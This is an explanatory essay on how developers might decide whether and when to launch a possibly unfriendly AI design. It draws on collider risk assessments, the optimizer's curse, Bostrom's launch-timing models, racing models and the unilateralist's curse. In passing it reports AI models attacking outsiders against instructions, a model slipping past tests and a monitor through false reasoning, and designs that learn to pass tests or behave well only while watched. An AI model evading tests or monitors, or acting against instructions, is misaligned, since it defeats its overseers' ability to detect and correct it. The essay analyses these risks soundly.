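Physicists had to make a safety argument of this kind before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that well-supported theory made this practically impossible. They also noted that high-energy particles from space have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and the stars are not exploding at an unusual rate.

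One group used evidence from the stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, and called this safe. Kent (2003), a physicist, objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that with 6 billion people alive, this bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

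The first group had also said that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were equal to the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. Kent did not claim that the risk was anywhere near that high. The bound was only an upper limit, and the true risk could have been zero. By his rule, a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was equal to it. A developer with 299 clean tests should therefore ask whether a system that commits a bad act in one task out of 100 would be acceptable.

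After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew its statement that the bounds alone were comfortable, though it still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from nature. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The conclusion held up, but Brookhaven had unknowingly relied on a flawed argument.

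Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the first group's paper. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk that the paper calculated. An extremely small calculated risk therefore adds little reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the later Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

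The weakest part of this reasoning is the estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call it overly bold to put that chance below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider without further argument. But a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger, and a strangelet disaster would still require several unlikely claims about physics to be true. Their point is stronger for an AI design, because models have already attacked outsiders against instructions and a developer whose safety argument fails has no body of theory comparable to physics to rely on.

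A second, independent argument can reduce the risk much more than refining the first. In the 1.09% example, if another argument for the same 0.1% reduced the chance that both were unsound from 10% to 1%, the total risk would fall to 0.2%. The 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued first that any black holes would evaporate. Any that did not would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, so their effects would already have been seen in nature. Any remaining dangerous kind would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

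The arguments have to be independent, however. Kent noted that the evidence from the Moon and stars also relied on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine both arguments. An AI developer might offer clean tests and monitoring after launch as two separate arguments, but a model that wrongly concludes its targets are simulated can get past both the tests and the monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a separate incident, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

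### Choosing the design that looks safest

A developer with several designs will prefer the one with the lowest estimated risk. That estimate is probably too low, even if the testers were unbiased, because a design is more likely to rank as safest if they happened to underestimate its risk. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

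Smith and Winkler (2007) later published a correction because an error in their simulation had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment in some other cases. Their general conclusion still held, so this is a good example of a calculation error in a sound argument.

The effect can be large for small risks, where estimates are easily wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose every design's true chance of being unfriendly is 1%, and the estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of about three.

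| Number of designs compared | Typical estimate for the one that looks safest | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1% |

With ten designs, the design with the lowest estimated risk looks about six times safer than it is. If success is worth 90.5, the developer would launch because the estimated risk is 0.17%, even though the true risk is nearly twice the break-even probability. The problem gets worse if the developer has tested some designs less thoroughly than others, because those designs have the least accurate estimates and are the most likely to look extremely safe by luck.

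Choosing the design with the lowest estimated risk can still be the best policy when the estimates are equally reliable, but the developer shouldn't take that estimate at face value. Smith and Winkler use a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the risk expected of a typical design. If the designs' true risks vary about as much as the estimates err, an estimate of 0.1% in a group whose typical risk is 1% should move halfway toward 1% on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.3%. The mean is higher, at about 0.44%, because the remaining uncertainty is skewed toward higher risks.

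Retraining a design until it passes causes a more serious problem. Suppose a design fails a test that friendly designs never fail, so the developer knows it is unfriendly. The developer then retrains it until it passes. If retraining corrects the design's aims half the time, and otherwise only makes it better at passing, the risk is now 50%. A developer who knew only that the design had passed a test that catches 90% of unfriendly designs would put the risk at 0.10%. The developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and selection and using them only on the final design. These tests have to differ enough from the others that practice on the others would not help an unfriendly design pass them.

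## Launching now or waiting for a safer design

The break-even rule compares launching a design now with never launching it, but a developer who waits can usually keep working on the design and launch it later at a lower risk. In the meantime, though, some other catastrophe could happen, and some of the people the AI might have helped will die. The best time to launch depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk and on what the developer is trying to protect.

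### When only humanity's survival counts

Assume that a friendly AI would end all background risk and an unfriendly one would cause extinction. Let p be the chance that the design would fail if the developer launched it today, h the background risk per year, and s the safety progress rate, which is the yearly proportion by which further work reduces p. Another year of work lowers the chance of failure by about s × p. But there is also a chance h of some other catastrophe during that year, which would destroy the 1 − p chance of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

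s × p > h × (1 − p), or in other words p > h/(h + s).

Bostrom credits a minimal model of this kind to Binder (2021). If the developer launches after t years, humanity's chance of survival is e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)), where p₀ is the risk at the start. This chance is highest if the developer launches when the risk has fallen to h/(h + s).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or just under 1%, so the design with a 1% chance of being unfriendly is a borderline case. If the risk falls by exactly 10% over each year, the continuous rate is 10.5%, which lowers the threshold to 0.94% and makes a wait of about seven months best. But that wait would improve humanity's chance of survival by only about 0.002 percentage points. Waiting ten years would lower that chance from 99% to 98.7%.

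Earlier, the same background risk justified launching any design with a risk below 3%, because the alternative was 30 years without the AI. The threshold is lower here because the developer can instead launch a safer version soon. If safety work made no progress, the threshold would be 100%. A constant background risk would eventually kill everyone, so even a tiny chance of a friendly AI would be better than waiting forever.

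The answer depends heavily on the background risk, h. If h is 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, the developer of the 1% design should wait about 22 years. If h is 1% a year, the developer should launch at once, even if the design's risk were as high as 8.7%.

The choice between launching and waiting can set one country's interests against everyone else's. A government that fears a nuclear attack, and counts only its own survival, might face a 1% risk of destruction each year, while humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk that a design is unfriendly from 12% to 5%. That government would now launch, although humanity would still be better off if it waited. Sharing the technique could therefore increase the total danger.

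### Why a long delay may cost very little

The survival rule leaves out the good that a friendly AI would have done during the wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this hardly matters to someone who gives full weight to future people. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the stars in our part of the universe means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, a long delay would use up only a tiny fraction of the time available, because galaxies last for billions of years. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

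By this arithmetic, halving the risk of the 1% design would be worth a delay of 5 million years, but only if nothing else would destroy humanity first. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. On this view, the lost time is negligible, and the reason not to wait too long is that something else could destroy humanity during the delay. The survival rule takes this danger into account. At that background risk, when p is small, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of failure by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

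The 2003 argument leads to a different conclusion for people who care only about those already alive. They have to weigh the chance of dying in a catastrophe against the chance of dying of old age before the AI arrives.

### When only the lives of existing people count

Bostrom's 2026 paper turns that comparison into a second rule. People now die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch they would die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. If the developer launches after t years, the average person can expect to live

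(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)) × 1/m₁

more years. The first part is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the rate of change to zero shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, so the developer should launch the 1% design immediately.

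Because m₁ is so small, this is almost the survival rule with m₀ in place of h. The thresholds differ by a factor of about 20 because an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, while humanity's assumed chance of extinction is 0.1%. Two developers could agree completely about a design with a 10% risk and the speed of safety work, and still disagree about whether to launch it.

The table applies both rules to the 1% design, with the background risk at 0.1% a year.

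| Yearly fall in the design's risk | Survival threshold | Best wait for survival | Life-years threshold | Best wait for life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | None | 93% | None |
| 1% | 9% | None | 69% | None |
| 10% | 0.94% | 7 months | 19% | None |
| 50% | 0.14% | 2.8 years | 3.4% | None |
| 90% | 0.04% | 1.4 years | 1.04% | None |
| 99% | 0.02% | 10 months | 0.5% | 1.7 months |

The developer should wait longest when the design's risk falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very slowly, a year's delay reduces it too little to justify the danger of waiting. If it falls very fast, the developer should aim for a much lower risk but will soon reach it. For example, when the goal is survival, the developer should delay the 1% design longer if its risk halves every year than if its risk falls by 90% a year.

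Bostrom finds the same pattern for designs that start out much more dangerous. These are some of his best waiting times for people who care about their expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
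| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The model doesn't justify every such gamble, since its limit on the risk of extinction is 97% even when safety work makes no progress. But under the model, a medieval population should have accepted a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, and then probably nobody would be alive today. This is a strong reason not to use the life-years rule alone.

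### Discounting the future

When Bostrom adds a discount rate, ρ, to the rule, the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + s). If safety progress is 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 19% to 15%. It also lengthens the best wait for a design with a 20% risk from 8 months to 2.6 years. Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit of success is centuries of extra life in the distant future, while a failed launch kills people now.

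The effect can reverse if success would also make life much better. An impatient person wants the better life to start soon, and waiting postpones it. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after success, the model recommends launching the 20% design immediately. But there is a limit to what quality can justify. Even if life after success were infinitely good, the developer should wait if the risk was above

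(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + s),

which is about 34% in this example. However large the prize, reducing the risk is worthwhile if it improves the chance of getting the prize by more than the delay reduces it.

A pause can look worse if the AI's main benefit is economic growth. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden considers an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year and carry a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A six-month pause cuts that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In his best case, pausing raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Houlden warns against taking the results literally, but if the favourable and unfavourable cases seem about equally likely, these figures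 support pausing.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Before a powerful system exists, researchers work with weaker ones and guess which methods will still apply. Once they have the powerful system, they can study it directly and use it to help. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next 12 months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

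If the system already exists and progress is 5% a year during the five-year period, the optimal pause in the model is zero for a 1% risk, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows. For a 20% risk, the 1.3-year pause cuts the risk almost in half, to about 10.5%, and the following five years would remove less than a quarter of what remained.

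Under the survival rule, the developer of the 1% design should instead wait the full 1.3 years, assuming the same burst of progress and a background risk of 0.1% a year. Waiting would cut the design's chance of failure from 1% to 0.52% and add 0.13% of background risk, for a total of 0.65%. This design was a borderline case under steady progress of 10% a year, but the burst makes it clearly worth delaying.

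Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the system quickly and then pause before full deployment. In some of his scenarios, building the system would normally take ten years but could be done immediately. If the starting risk is 20%, the best plan in his model is then to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch almost nine years early. The case for a late pause is stronger than the case for rushing to reach it, because it assumes only that people learn more from the real system than from guesses about it. Rushing makes sense only if the burst of safety progress during the pause would be just as large after ten fewer years of preparation, and if saving the lives of existing people is worth the extra risk.

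### What it is worth to find out first

Waiting can also help developers who don't improve the design, by giving them time to learn how dangerous it is. In the previous section's example, the safety argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and the average risk is 1.09% (0.1% if the argument is sound and 10% if it isn't). If success is worth 91 points, launching now is worth 91 × 0.9891 = 90.01 points, compared with 90 for holding back.

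Now imagine that outside experts could tell the developer for certain whether the argument is sound. If it is, the developer launches, and the expected value is 91 × 0.999 = 90.91. If it isn't, the developer holds back and keeps the 90 points. Before hearing the answer, the developer can expect

0.9 × 90.91 + 0.1 × 90 = 90.82 points.

The information is worth 0.81 points, most of the one point that a successful launch could add. It would also cut the chance of catastrophe from 1.09% to 0.09%. The developer should be willing to accept any delay that loses less than 0.81 points. Even a check that caught only half of unsound arguments, and never rejected a sound one, would be worth about 0.4 points.

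Information has this value only if it could change the decision. If success were worth 100 points, the break-even probability would be 10%. Launching and not launching would then be equally good if the argument turned out to be unsound, so even learning this would give the developer no reason to hold back. The experts' answer would be worth nothing unless it also helped the developer fix the design.

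The developer also has to learn whether the design is friendly before launching it, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. Launching would be a low-risk test if the developer could always switch off an unfriendly design in time.

Bostrom adds tests to his model of a late pause. The system's starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing its test. The developer now launches early if the tests go well and waits if they go badly, instead of picking a launch date in advance.

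Testing can delay a launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer no longer has to hold back systems that are probably safe. The expected benefit is positive in all eight scenarios, from 0.06% to 3.6%. These gains are small partly because the tests are weak. However, the model assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well during it.

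### Launching gradually

A developer can also release a design to a few users first and expand later. Economists who study new technologies distinguish between learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using it more, and learning by waiting, in which the evidence comes with time. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 model of regulation includes only learning by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In its model, a firm can stop expanding a technology but can never reduce its scale. Expanding slowly therefore lets the firm stop at a small scale if bad news arrives later, but it delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

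The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best response is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. The firm may go slower, because if a firm more willing to gamble than society prefers to hold back, society should prefer that too. This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows or wants, and the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

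Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight. More powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and people have learned a great deal from building them. This is a fair argument for learning by doing, but it applies to systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Their result also assumes that a dangerous technology does more harm at a larger scale. A small release of the 1% design would be a good test if an unfriendly version would show its aims before it could do irreversible damage. But a small release would be as dangerous as a full one if a few copies were enough to cause the catastrophe, and it would be uninformative if the design would behave well until it had spread widely.

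### What if the assumptions about waiting are wrong?

The most uncertain number in both rules is s, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan notes. AI systems may now be making this research much more productive, but developers still have no figure to put into the formula.

A developer who doesn't know how quickly a design's risk will fall can still compare launching now with waiting. Suppose the design has a 1% risk of catastrophe, which will fall by either 50% or 1% a year, with equal chances, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If the developer waits 2.8 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.42% with fast progress and 1.25% with slow progress, for an average of 0.84%. Launching now carries a 1% risk either way, so waiting is better on average. The developer could lower the average further by launching early if the first year's work barely reduced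 the risk.

Safety research may also be able to remove only part of the risk. If it could remove only half of the 1%, at a rate of 10% a year, the first year of waiting would reduce the risk by about 0.05 percentage points but add 0.1 points of background risk, so the developer should launch immediately.

A pause may also go badly, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. If it comes too early, people may see it as pointless and refuse a later pause that would help more. Work may move to less careful developers, or improvements in chips and algorithms may build up and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily uses its lead to wait, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But such leads now last only a few months, much less than the 1.3 years in his model.

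A global ban could have the opposite problem and never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. If the 1.3-year pause for the 1% design stretched to 30 years, the design's own risk would fall to about 0.25%, but the total chance of catastrophe would be about 3.2%, more than three times the risk of launching at once.

Finally, the danger of waiting may increase. Powerful AI systems that fall short of the new design could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk falls from 1.3 years to about 6 months. Under the survival rule, a greater danger also favors launching sooner, but only if a friendly version of the design would remove that danger. Under this rule, a higher risk of war would not be a reason to launch sooner if the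 friendly version could do nothing to prevent a war.

Some of the background risk may come from the developer's own products. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a more capable model from the danger of keeping existing models in use, and notes that a pause stops only the first. A developer that restricts its riskiest existing models during a pause can therefore make waiting safer and give itself more time to work on the new design.

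## Repeated launches and competing developers

A developer whose first launch goes well will probably want to launch more designs. If each new design has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n launches is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 launches. To keep the total risk of 50 launches down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk of each one to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

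The break-even test gives some protection if the developer updates the baseline after each launch. Suppose the baseline is worth 90 points, catastrophe is worth 0, and each friendly design adds one point. The break-even probability is 1/91 for the first launch and 1/92 for the second, and it keeps falling because each success leaves more to lose. At the tenth launch it reaches 1%, the risk of each launch, so the developer should stop after nine. Nine launches carry a total risk of 8.6% and have an expected value of 99 × 0.914, or 90.4 points, which is hardly better than never launching. A developer who kept using the first launch's break-even probability of 1.1% would approve all 50 launches, which have an expected value of only 140 × 0.605, or 84.7 points.

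The same arithmetic applies to a whole industry. If ten companies each launch five such designs, each company imposes a risk of 4.9%, but together they impose a risk of 39%.

### When launches share a flaw

A developer who runs 50 copies of one design takes the 1% risk only once. An upgrade is more like a new launch because, as Gan points out, nobody yet knows the stronger model's properties.

Different designs can also fail together. If one training method produced all 50, and the only danger is a 1% chance that the method is faulty, the total risk is 1%. If half of each design's 1% risk comes from the shared method and half is specific to that design, the total is about 23%.

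A shared safety argument has a similar effect. The earlier design had an average risk of 1.09% because its safety argument had a 10% chance of being unsound. Fifty independent risks of that size would combine to a 42% chance of catastrophe. If all 50 launches rely on the same argument, the total is 14%, mostly from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If it is unsound, each launch carries a 10% risk, and catastrophe is almost certain over 50 launches. A developer who plans to reuse an argument 50 times therefore has much more reason to check it than one who will use it once.

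Shared flaws are worse than independent ones when one design is supposed to guard against another. Suppose a second design monitors the first, and catastrophe happens only if both are unfriendly. If each has an independent 1% chance of being unfriendly, the chance that both are is 0.01%. If they share the flaw, that chance is 1%, and the monitor adds no safety.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

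Suppose a rival is about to launch a design with a 5% risk. The developer of the 1% design might argue that launching first would make everyone safer. That is true if it stops the rival, because the risk falls from 5% to 1%. If the rival launches anyway, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%.

If only survival counts and the rival would otherwise certainly launch, going first reduces the total risk when it has more than about a 19% chance of stopping the rival. This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the rival would otherwise have only a 50% chance of launching, the threshold rises to 39%. If the rival would certainly launch, but would cut corners if it were second and so raise its own risk to 8%, the threshold rises to about 50%.

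The developer therefore needs evidence about how a launch would stop the rival. The launch might take so many customers that the rival's investors withdrew, or give governments a way to detect and block dangerous systems. Useful evidence includes how close the rival is to launching, what it did after other companies' launches, and whether it has promised to stop in certain circumstances. AI companies have so far answered each other's releases with their own, which suggests that both designs would be launched. In that case, going first helps only if it lowers the rival's risk from 5% to about 4%, perhaps by demonstrating better safety methods, which the developer could share without launching.

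Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version) gives a form of the argument from rivals. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. But the new policy also includes commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that competitors are doing the same. A rival with such a policy might hold back if others did, so the developer can't assume that the rival will launch whatever happens.

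AI Impacts distinguishes between whether people are building AI as fast as they can and whether doing so is in their interest, a distinction that people who use this argument often miss. Many developers may be going fast because they have misjudged the incentives, and only the incentives could justify giving up on coordination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that a race to general AI was under way, although they accepted that some people believed it was.

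By 2026, this belief and the wish to escape the race were both common inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Such public statements from people at rival companies suggest that rivals could be persuaded to stop.

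Acting on the argument can also create the situation it describes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds for fear of falling behind. The companies create the competition they fear if they all act on that fear, and they would no longer have this reason for the mistreatment if they all ignored it.

### The unilateralist's curse

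Developers who don't care about winning can still collectively take too much risk. Suppose five developers can each launch the same bad design, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants what is best for everyone, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The bias toward action arises because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and his decision alone was enough to start a plague of rabbits.

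The simplest remedy is for the developers to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, or if they still disagree afterwards, each should consider what being the only one in favour would imply about the design. Suppose a developer starts with a 1% credence that a design is unsafe, and everyone involved judges designs correctly 90% of the time. If this developer judges the design safe and four independent developers judge it unsafe, the credence that it is unsafe should rise to 88%. This applies only if the other four have examined the design, because a company that has never seen it hasn't rejected it.

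Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to the group, through existing laws and institutions or a majority vote. If the five developers voted, the bad design would win only if at least three misjudged it, which has a 0.9% chance of happening. When a vote is impossible, each developer can try to predict the outcome and act on that. The paper's historical model is the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar set safety guidelines the next year.

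Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because any one of them could block a good design. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Voting also doesn't correct shared mistakes. If all five rely on the same test, and that test has a 10% chance of passing a bad design, the chance of a launch is 10% with or without a vote.

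The usual objection is that people who acted alone against their peers' opinion have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought the amount of it closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is more favourable to acting alone, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly apply the curse to all agents, including those who already allow for their own fallibility. However, the historical record only weakly supports launching an AI design, because people survived the mistakes of those who acted alone and could correct some of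 them.

### How competition makes developers less careful

Developers who want to win have a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

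Suppose no team knows how capable it is. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ is 1 and enmity is at the model's maximum (e = 1), the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

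Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to neglect safety. The model assumes that any team could make its AI perfectly safe by accepting a slower pace, so these percentages are not forecasts. But under these incentives, a developer who would choose a 1% risk alone might accept a much higher one in a race.

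Gan's model measures the same pressure by how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) before a company accepts it. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a delay gives safety research more time. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing company requires 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience, and 0.005 comes from ignoring the two thirds of the added danger that falls on the other companies. The remaining 0.075 comes from the company's better chance of winning the market if it arrives earlier.

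In the earlier example, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule extends the time to 69 months and cuts the risk to 5.8%. If the risk from racing is 25%, the rule cuts it to 3.8%. But the rule is close to a ban, since in the 75% case it reduces capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. If the rule may delay the result by no more than a year, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%.

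Gan also calculates what happens if only one company adopts the common rule's pace. Its two rivals slow down only a little, from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-percentage-point reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it is still large, so one company's restraint can make a difference even in a model built around competition. The result depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize the rivals might speed up instead.

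Safety requirements reduce risk less than they seem to if companies remain free to race. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% makes racing feel safer, so the companies put 75% into capability research and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

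### When self-interest favours stopping

Competitors can also hold back because a catastrophe would end their own profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Running ahead of that knowledge exposes both firms to disaster. The firms race if the hazard is low and keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high. At intermediate hazard levels, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

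As a rough example, suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms could. Keeping to the safe pace would lower that growth by 5 percentage points, so they will slow down only if racing carries a hazard equivalent to at least 5% a year. Society might want to stop them at a far lower hazard than that, since in this model the firms count only their own lost profits.

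Fudenberg and Koh, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a firm that cheats can build a long lead before the other notices. The conclusions differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Real developers can respond too, so openness about unreleased systems would probably help any agreement to slow down.

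In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. They value winning safely at 1, losing a winner-takes-all race at 0, and loss of control at −C for both states. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and gives the value of C above which a state does better to pause.

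| Type of race | If the other state pauses | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small leads matter a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, small leads matter less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit, small leads matter a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. A government that thinks extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore pause even if its rival doesn't.

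A state that is ahead may pause alone. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it prefers to pause once C is above about 1.4, while the other state keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium at present, but that this room is growing as people become more worried about losing control. Their result depends heavily on how they define a pause. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI is certain to be safe. The model therefore compares racing with a slower approach that removes all the danger and has no penalty for delay. If the slower approach still left a 1% risk, or postponed the benefits by decades, a state would need a higher C before pausing was in its interest.

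## Objections to deciding by expected value

Choosing the option with the highest expected value assumes that the developer can put one number on the risk and that a gamble is worth its average outcome. It also assumes that a disaster should count in proportion to its probability, even when that probability is small, and that benefits to some people can make up for harm to others. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions, and some think a developer should not weigh extinction against benefits at all.

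### When the risk is a range

In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, the LessWrong user XiXiDu (2010) asked for a formula that people could fill in with their own estimates of the danger from AI. Goertzel replied that he would like to see one too, but expected the answer to be too spread out to support either the Scary Idea or complacency.

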